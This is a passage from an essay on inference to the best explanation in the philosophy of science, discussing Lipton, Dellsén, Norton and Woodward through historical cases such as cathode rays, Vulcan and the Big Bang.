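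Dellsén objects that ranking can be reliable in a weaker sense. A skilled logician who starts from false premises can reach false conclusions without any error in her logic. Similarly, scientists might rank theories correctly relative to background theories that are false. When Alfred Wegener proposed in the early twentieth century that the continents drift, geologists preferred the view that they stay where they are, partly because accepted geophysics implied that continents couldn't move so fast. Geologists ranked the theories correctly given that geophysics, and they changed the ranking once the geophysics changed.

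Lipton can say that this changes the argument. Van Fraassen's objection was interesting because it seemed to work even if scientists would recognise the truth when they saw it. The geologists who ranked correctly relative to false beliefs did not recognise it. Lipton therefore seems to have refuted the argument in its original form. But he has only shown that the two abilities go together, and van Fraassen could respond by doubting both. Lipton thinks this would make van Fraassen a sceptic about nearly all induction, but it needn't, because van Fraassen's doubts mostly concern things nobody can observe. He can accept that scientists have many true beliefs about tides and symptoms while doubting that their lists of theories about unobservable causes usually include the right one.

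One might try to guarantee that the truth is on the list by adding "none of the above", and Lipton suggested something like this. Douven, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article on abduction, points out that this rarely helps. Suppose the list contains Einstein's special theory of relativity and Lorentz's rival theory, on which light travels through an invisible medium called the ether. "Neither theory is true" makes no definite predictions, so it would rank last as an explanation, if we could rank it at all, even though some unknown theory that it covers might be better than both.

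Another defence is that background knowledge excludes so many hypotheses that a short list is likely to include the true one. Cabrera's *Inference to the Best Explanation* discusses this defence using a case in which background knowledge misled people. In 1905 Einstein proposed that light comes in particles, to explain how it knocks electrons out of metals. Most physicists rejected this for about twenty years, because only waves seemed able to explain how light bends and interferes. In 1916 the experimenter Robert Millikan called the hypothesis "bold, not to say reckless". Cabrera replies that bad background beliefs would spoil any method of induction. That is a fair defence of IBE against other methods, but it gives no reason to think the physicists' next short list will be better.

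Lipton's threshold doesn't solve the problem either. As Dellsén points out, scientists who accepted a theory that turned out to be false presumably thought it was good enough. He suggests asking instead how a hypothesis has fared over time. As evidence accumulates, it becomes less plausible that some other hypothesis could explain it all equally well. Repeated failure to find a better explanation is further evidence that there isn't one. He calls this process "explanatory consolidation". It improves on a threshold because it gives scientists something to do, but it can still lead them to accept a false theory. By 1850 Newton's theory of gravitation had consolidated about as well as any theory could, and nobody had yet thought of general relativity.

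Sometimes we can avoid the choice by inferring less. The best explanation of how life began may be that it started with self-replicating RNA molecules, but explanations that start with other nucleic acids (PNA, TNA and GNA) are nearly as good. Dellsén proposes inferring only what the best few explanations have in common, in this case that life began with some nucleic acid. Including more explanations makes the conclusion safer but less informative, and he says the number to include depends on the circumstances.

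### The success of science

If scientists' explanations were mostly false, it would be strange that science works so well. In the 1980s the philosopher Richard Boyd used this thought to argue for IBE. Scientists rely on accepted theories when they design experiments, interpret data and choose between hypotheses, and their methods keep producing theories that predict well. Boyd thought the best explanation of this success is that the theories they rely on are at least approximately true. Since scientists arrived at most of those theories by IBE, he concluded that IBE is reliable.

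Larry Laudan and Arthur Fine objected that Boyd's argument is circular because it uses an inference to the best explanation to show that such inferences are reliable. Stathis Psillos defended Boyd by distinguishing two kinds of circularity. A premise-circular argument includes its conclusion among its premises and is always worthless. A rule-circular argument uses the rule of inference that it defends, which Psillos thinks can be acceptable if using the rule doesn't guarantee a favourable verdict. Boyd's argument meets this condition, since the best explanation of scientific success might have turned out to be something other than true theories.

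In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Douven answers with a parody in which scientists always infer the *worst* explanation of their evidence. Their theories are hopeless. When they ask why, they notice that the worst explanation of this failure is that inference to the worst explanation is reliable. Following their rule, they conclude that it is reliable. Their argument is rule-circular in the same way as Boyd's, and nothing guaranteed the result in advance.

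Psillos excludes the parody by adding the condition that we must have no reason to doubt the rule. The imaginary scientists have plenty of reasons to doubt theirs, starting with their hopeless theories. But people who use IBE also accept falsehoods, and as Douven says, nobody has worked out how many should make us distrust it. The condition also makes Boyd's argument largely unnecessary, because if we must check how often a rule has failed before using it to defend itself, we might as well judge it by that record directly.

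Psillos thinks the argument can reassure people who already trust IBE that their views fit together, but he doesn't expect it to convert anyone. It does reassure them, although the imaginary scientists could be reassured about their own views in the same way.

Several philosophers, including Rom Harré and Philip Kitcher, have defended IBE by pointing to its record. Each success, such as the inference to Neptune, supports the claim that IBE is reliable, much as each black raven supports the claim that all ravens are black. This argument relies on ordinary induction, so it isn't circular. But we also have to count the failures, such as the inference to Vulcan, and decide what counts as a success. An astronomer saw Neptune through a telescope, but for a theory about things nobody can see, we may have to rely on IBE again to decide whether the inference succeeded.

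A good record would also show only that whatever scientists did was reliable. Boyd and the defenders of the record both assume that scientists reached their theories by ranking explanations. But if nobody can state the rule for ranking them, it is unclear why we should think that all these successes came from one kind of inference.

### Day and Kincaid, and Norton's material theory

Timothy Day and Harold Kincaid argued in 1994 that appeals to the best explanation don't share a single method. In a passage quoted in Norton's *The Material Theory of Induction*, they claim that people who make such appeals are implicitly relying on empirical assumptions about the subject, and that "it is the substantive assumptions that do the real work". On this view, when a geologist and a detective each infer the best explanation, their reasoning may have little in common.

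Norton's general theory of induction leads to the same conclusion. He thinks that facts about the subject justify inductive inferences, and that no rule covers all such inferences. For example, if a few samples of the element bismuth melt at 271 °C, we can infer that all bismuth does, because samples of an element generally share their melting point. If a few samples of wax melt at 91 °C, we can't infer that all wax does, because "wax" covers many different mixtures, so no similar fact justifies the inference.

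Norton examined well-known scientific cases of IBE, hoping to find a feature of good explanations that earns them support. He found none, but he did find that scientists in these cases argue in two steps. They first show that a rival theory contradicts the evidence or carries an "evidential debt", meaning that it needs assumptions for which there is no evidence. They then assume, often without saying so, that no other theory would do better. The table gives some of his examples.

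| Theory that scientists favoured | Rival | What counted against the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Separate creation of each species | Traits with no function, such as the webbed feet of geese that rarely swim |
| Geology shaped slowly by causes still at work | Violent causes that no longer operate | No independent evidence of such causes |
| Cathode rays are charged particles | Cathode rays are waves in the ether | A uniform magnetic field bends the rays |
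| The Big Bang | A universe in a steady state | It couldn't account for the particular form of the cosmic background radiation |

### Thomson and Lenard

The dispute over cathode rays shows most clearly how an inference can depend on facts. These rays stream from the negative terminal of a glass tube when most of the air has been pumped out and a high voltage is applied. In 1894 the German physicist Philipp Lenard framed the question as whether the rays were a process in matter, like sound, or in the ether, like light. Light can cross a vacuum, but sound can't. Lenard found that cathode rays kept going even when he had removed almost all the gas, and concluded that they were waves in the ether.

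He knew that a magnet bends the rays as it would a stream of negatively charged particles. He dismissed this as a superficial resemblance because the amount of bending stayed the same whatever gas the rays passed through. A stream of charge should also push back on a magnet, and Heinrich Hertz had looked for this effect with a delicately balanced magnet and found nothing.

In 1897 the English physicist J. J. Thomson reported that cathode rays gave a negative charge to a metal vessel, and that both electric and magnetic fields deflected them. Experiments with the two kinds of field gave the same ratio of mass to charge, whatever metal the rays came from. Thomson wrote that he could "see no escape from the conclusion" that the rays were charged particles.

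As Norton points out, this shows that particles fit the evidence, but not that waves don't. Thomson had given his argument against waves a year earlier. In a uniform magnetic field, the rays move in a circle. For a particle with mass m, charge e and speed v moving at right angles to a field of strength B, this is easy to explain. The magnetic force is always at right angles to the motion, so it changes the particle's direction but not its speed, and

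$$evB = \frac{mv^2}{r}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad r = \frac{mv}{eB}.$$

Everything on the right is constant, so the radius r is constant too, and the path is a circle. A wave, by contrast, bends when part of it travels faster than the rest. Desert mirages appear because light travels slightly faster in the hot air near the ground and curves upwards. But a uniform field is the same everywhere, so it can't make one part of a wave travel faster than another. Thomson concluded that such a field couldn't bend a wave.

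Thomson's inference relied mainly on the assumptions that the rays had to be either matter or waves in the ether, and that a field could bend waves only by changing their speed from place to place. The second assumption is false. In 1927 Clinton Davisson and Lester Germer scattered electrons off a nickel crystal and found the kind of pattern that waves produce. According to quantum theory, a uniform magnetic field can bend an electron's wave into a circle without speeding up any part of it. Norton considers Thomson's inference as good as any of its kind. It went wrong because a particular belief about waves was false, and we can see this without mentioning loveliness.

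This is a persuasive account of what refuted the ether waves, or seemed to. But Thomson also complained more generally that nobody could predict anything from the ether theory because its laws were unknown, whereas the particle theory was definite enough to yield predictions. This precision is one of Lipton's virtues, but Thomson called it an advantage "for purposes of research" and didn't offer it as evidence. That fits the view that scientists should use explanatory virtues to decide what to investigate, not what to believe.

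A defender of IBE might also say that "evidential debt" is a new name for being ad hoc, which was on Harman's list in 1965. Norton answers that the debt matters only because evidence is missing. Hugo von Seeliger tried to explain Mercury's orbit by the pull of dust around the Sun. If astronomers had found enough dust, his explanation would have been acceptable, however contrived it had seemed. This answer is convincing about Seeliger, but it doesn't remove the need for judgement. Darwin had evidential debts too, since he needed the Earth to be extremely old and couldn't show the stages by which the eye had evolved. Anyone who accepted his theory had to judge these debts more tolerable than those of his opponents.

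Norton thinks his theory explains why Darwin's readers disagreed. They all read the same book, so if its evidence and arguments had been enough to settle the matter, some of them must have been bad at logic. A more charitable explanation is that they had different background beliefs, for instance about whether a creator would give an animal a useless trait. Kuhn would say that they could also have weighed the same considerations differently. We can't tell from the disagreement alone whether Norton or Kuhn is right.

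### Woodward: ruling out the rivals

Norton leaves open how scientists can know that no other theory would do better. Woodward (2025) offers some answers in *The Place of Explanation in Scientific Inquiry*, as part of an argument that good science proceeds by "inference to the only explanation". This is essentially the elimination of rival explanations that Bird found in Semmelweis's work.

Woodward argues, by comparison with prediction, that a theory's explanatory power isn't evidence for it. A method of forecasting earthquakes to the minute would be very valuable if it were accurate, but that is no reason to believe it is accurate. Similarly, a hypothesis that would explain a great deal if it were true is worth investigating, but that is no reason to believe it.

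His main example concerns correlations. Suppose people who take a certain vitamin have fewer heart attacks. Perhaps the vitamin protects them, or perhaps richer people are both healthier and more likely to buy vitamins. The first explanation is simpler because it involves one causal link rather than two, but nobody should accept it for that reason. Researchers would instead give the vitamin to people chosen at random, so that rich people are about as common among those who get it as among those who don't.

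Lipton could reply that a correlation alone doesn't make either explanation good enough to infer. That would give the right verdict about the vitamin, but only because the threshold for "good enough" is so vague that we could use it to justify any verdict. Another of Woodward's examples is weaker. He says that adding a specific mechanism to the hypothesis that aspirin relieves headaches makes it a better explanation but no more credible. That is true, but the hypotheses with and without the mechanism are compatible, and Lipton's model applies only to competitors.

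Elimination faces its own version of the bad lot problem, since the true explanation may be missing from the list. Woodward replies that a random trial makes a whole class of rivals unlikely at once, including causes that nobody has thought of. Similarly, physicists who test general relativity can describe its rivals by a small set of principles and measurable numbers. When they confirm the principle that all bodies fall alike, for example, they exclude every theory that violates it. Woodward also argues that philosophers tend to read too much into theories. He thinks we should understand Newton's theory as approximately correct about how motions depend on masses and distances where gravity is weak and speeds are low. Understood this way, it has no known rival, and general relativity doesn't refute it.

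This last reply makes elimination much easier, but it relies partly on hindsight. In 1859 Leverrier didn't know where Newton's theory stopped being accurate enough. Mercury moves slowly compared with light, and the Sun's gravity is weak by the standards of general relativity, so the theory was approximately correct for Mercury's orbit. It still wasn't accurate enough to account for the orbit fully, and Leverrier inferred a planet that didn't exist.

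Woodward takes Thomson's "no escape" as a sign that he was eliminating rivals, while Douven takes the same words as an example of IBE. When only one plausible explanation is left, both methods select it, so cases like this can't show which one scientists use. We need a case in which two theories survive all the tests and scientists accept the lovelier one. Defenders of IBE often cite special relativity and Lorentz's ether theory, which make the same predictions. Most physicists believe Einstein's theory and think there is no ether.

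On Woodward's account, theories are rivals only if they differ about what depends on what, in ways that lead to different predictions. Einstein's and Lorentz's theories don't, so they would not be rivals. If so, physicists who deny that the ether exists have gone beyond what elimination can justify. Some people will accept this, but others will think physicists obviously have good reason to deny that the ether exists, and will need something like loveliness or simplicity to say what the reason is.

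Woodward's argument is about how scientists ought to reason, and he doesn't doubt that people sometimes infer the best explanation. Lipton's description of how people reason could therefore be correct even if Woodward is right.

### A method that varies with its subject

Defenders of IBE can accept much of what Norton says. In "The Fine Structure of Inference to the Best Explanation" (2007), Psillos argues that philosophers should stop looking for rules of inference that anyone could apply mechanically to any subject. He holds that what makes one explanation better than another depends on rich background information about the case, and that this is not a defect in IBE.

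Dellsén develops a similar view, which he calls contextualism, on which the features that indicate truth depend on what we are explaining and what we already believe about it. The biologist Francis Crick thought that simplicity was a useful guide in physics but a dangerous one in biology. Wesley Salmon noted that anthropologists and sociologists sometimes prefer complex explanations because they expect complex causes. Even physicists do not always prefer simplicity. Paul Dirac wrote in 1931 that since quantum mechanics allows magnets with only one pole, it would be surprising if there weren't any. A physicist who wanted as few kinds of thing as possible would have expected there to be none.

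A single method can vary in this way. Doctors look for different signs in a baby and in an old man, and we call both examinations diagnosis. But contextualism comes close to the advice to "infer the likeliest explanation", which Lipton rejected as trivial. Dellsén allows that in principle any easily identified feature of a theory could count in its favour, if our background beliefs suggest that true explanations in that field tend to have it. We should then prefer the hypothesis that looks most like the truth, judging by what we know of the subject, which is sensible but nearly the same advice. Dellsén can add that the features scientists actually use are mostly familiar, such as scope and simplicity. He also describes abductive reasoning as a collection of strategies for approximating reasoning with probabilities, so he agrees with Norton that there are many kinds of inference here, but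 thinks they have a common purpose.

A single method should at least not lead us to contradict ourselves, and Nevin Climenhaga has shown that IBE can. Dellsén illustrates the problem with flight in birds and insects. Either they inherited it from a common flying ancestor or it evolved separately in each. Suppose we rank explanations by how probable they make the evidence, and a common ancestor gives it a probability of 0.3. Separate evolution gives it 0.5 if birds and insects faced similar pressures to fly, and 0.02 if they didn't. If similar pressures have a probability of 0.2, then separate evolution as a whole gives the evidence a probability of

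$$0.2\times 0.5 + 0.8\times 0.02 = 0.116.$$

If we compare the two broad explanations, we should infer a common flying ancestor. But if we split each of them according to whether the pressures were similar, the best of the four is separate evolution under similar pressures, at 0.5, so we would infer that there was no common flying ancestor. To avoid the contradiction, we have to decide how finely to divide the explanations before we rank them. Contextualists can say that this also depends on the context, but they then have to explain what in the context settles it.

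### Criticising and teaching an unstated standard

Even if scientists can't state the standard by which they judge explanations, we can criticise them for applying it badly, though it may seem that nobody could teach it to a student. We often criticise people's judgement without knowing how they reach it. For example, we can find out whether a weather forecaster is any good by comparing her forecasts with the weather, even if she can't explain how she makes them.

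A record of this kind is the best check where results come quickly and often. It works less well for large theories. The physicists who rejected Einstein's particles of light waited about twenty years to learn they were wrong, and few of them made enough such judgements to have a meaningful record.

People also argue from one case to another. If you accept one inference, you should accept a second that resembles it, or point to a relevant difference. Darwin defended his method this way, writing that people use it in ordinary life and that the wave theory of light "has thus been arrived at". A critic could have answered, also without a formula, that the wave theory had better evidence or that optics and natural history differ in some important way. But people can disagree about which cases are alike, and a precedent can turn out to be flawed, as when physicists later found that light isn't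 simply a wave.

Norton's theory makes criticism easier than either of these suggests. If an inference depends on particular facts, a critic can dispute those facts. Lenard did this when he cited Hertz's magnet against the particle theory, and Thomson did it when he argued that a uniform field couldn't bend a wave. They didn't need to agree on what makes an explanation good. In his Nobel lecture, Lenard called Thomson's experiments decisive, but he still denied that the rays were matter and said they were pure electricity.

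Agreement among trained judges is the weakest of the checks. Thomson reported that German physicists were almost unanimous that cathode rays were a process in the ether, while he and others in England thought they were particles. Both sides were highly trained, and the Germans' agreement may have come more from shared teachers than from the evidence (Lenard had been Hertz's student). Agreement is better evidence when the judges trained in different places and started with different expectations.

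Students could learn a standard of this kind from examples, as Kuhn thought they do, but the examples have to be good. Norton complains that simplified histories make famous inferences look immediate. In the usual story of the Big Bang, Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson found an unexpected hiss in their radio antenna in 1964, and the Big Bang explained it. But almost any theory of the universe could have accommodated some background radiation. Scientists needed years of measurement to establish the radiation's exact form, and further argument to show that rival theories couldn't account for it. A student who learns only the short version will learn to trust an explanation because it is striking. To learn when not to trust one, she also needs to study cases like Vulcan, in which a striking explanation was wrong.
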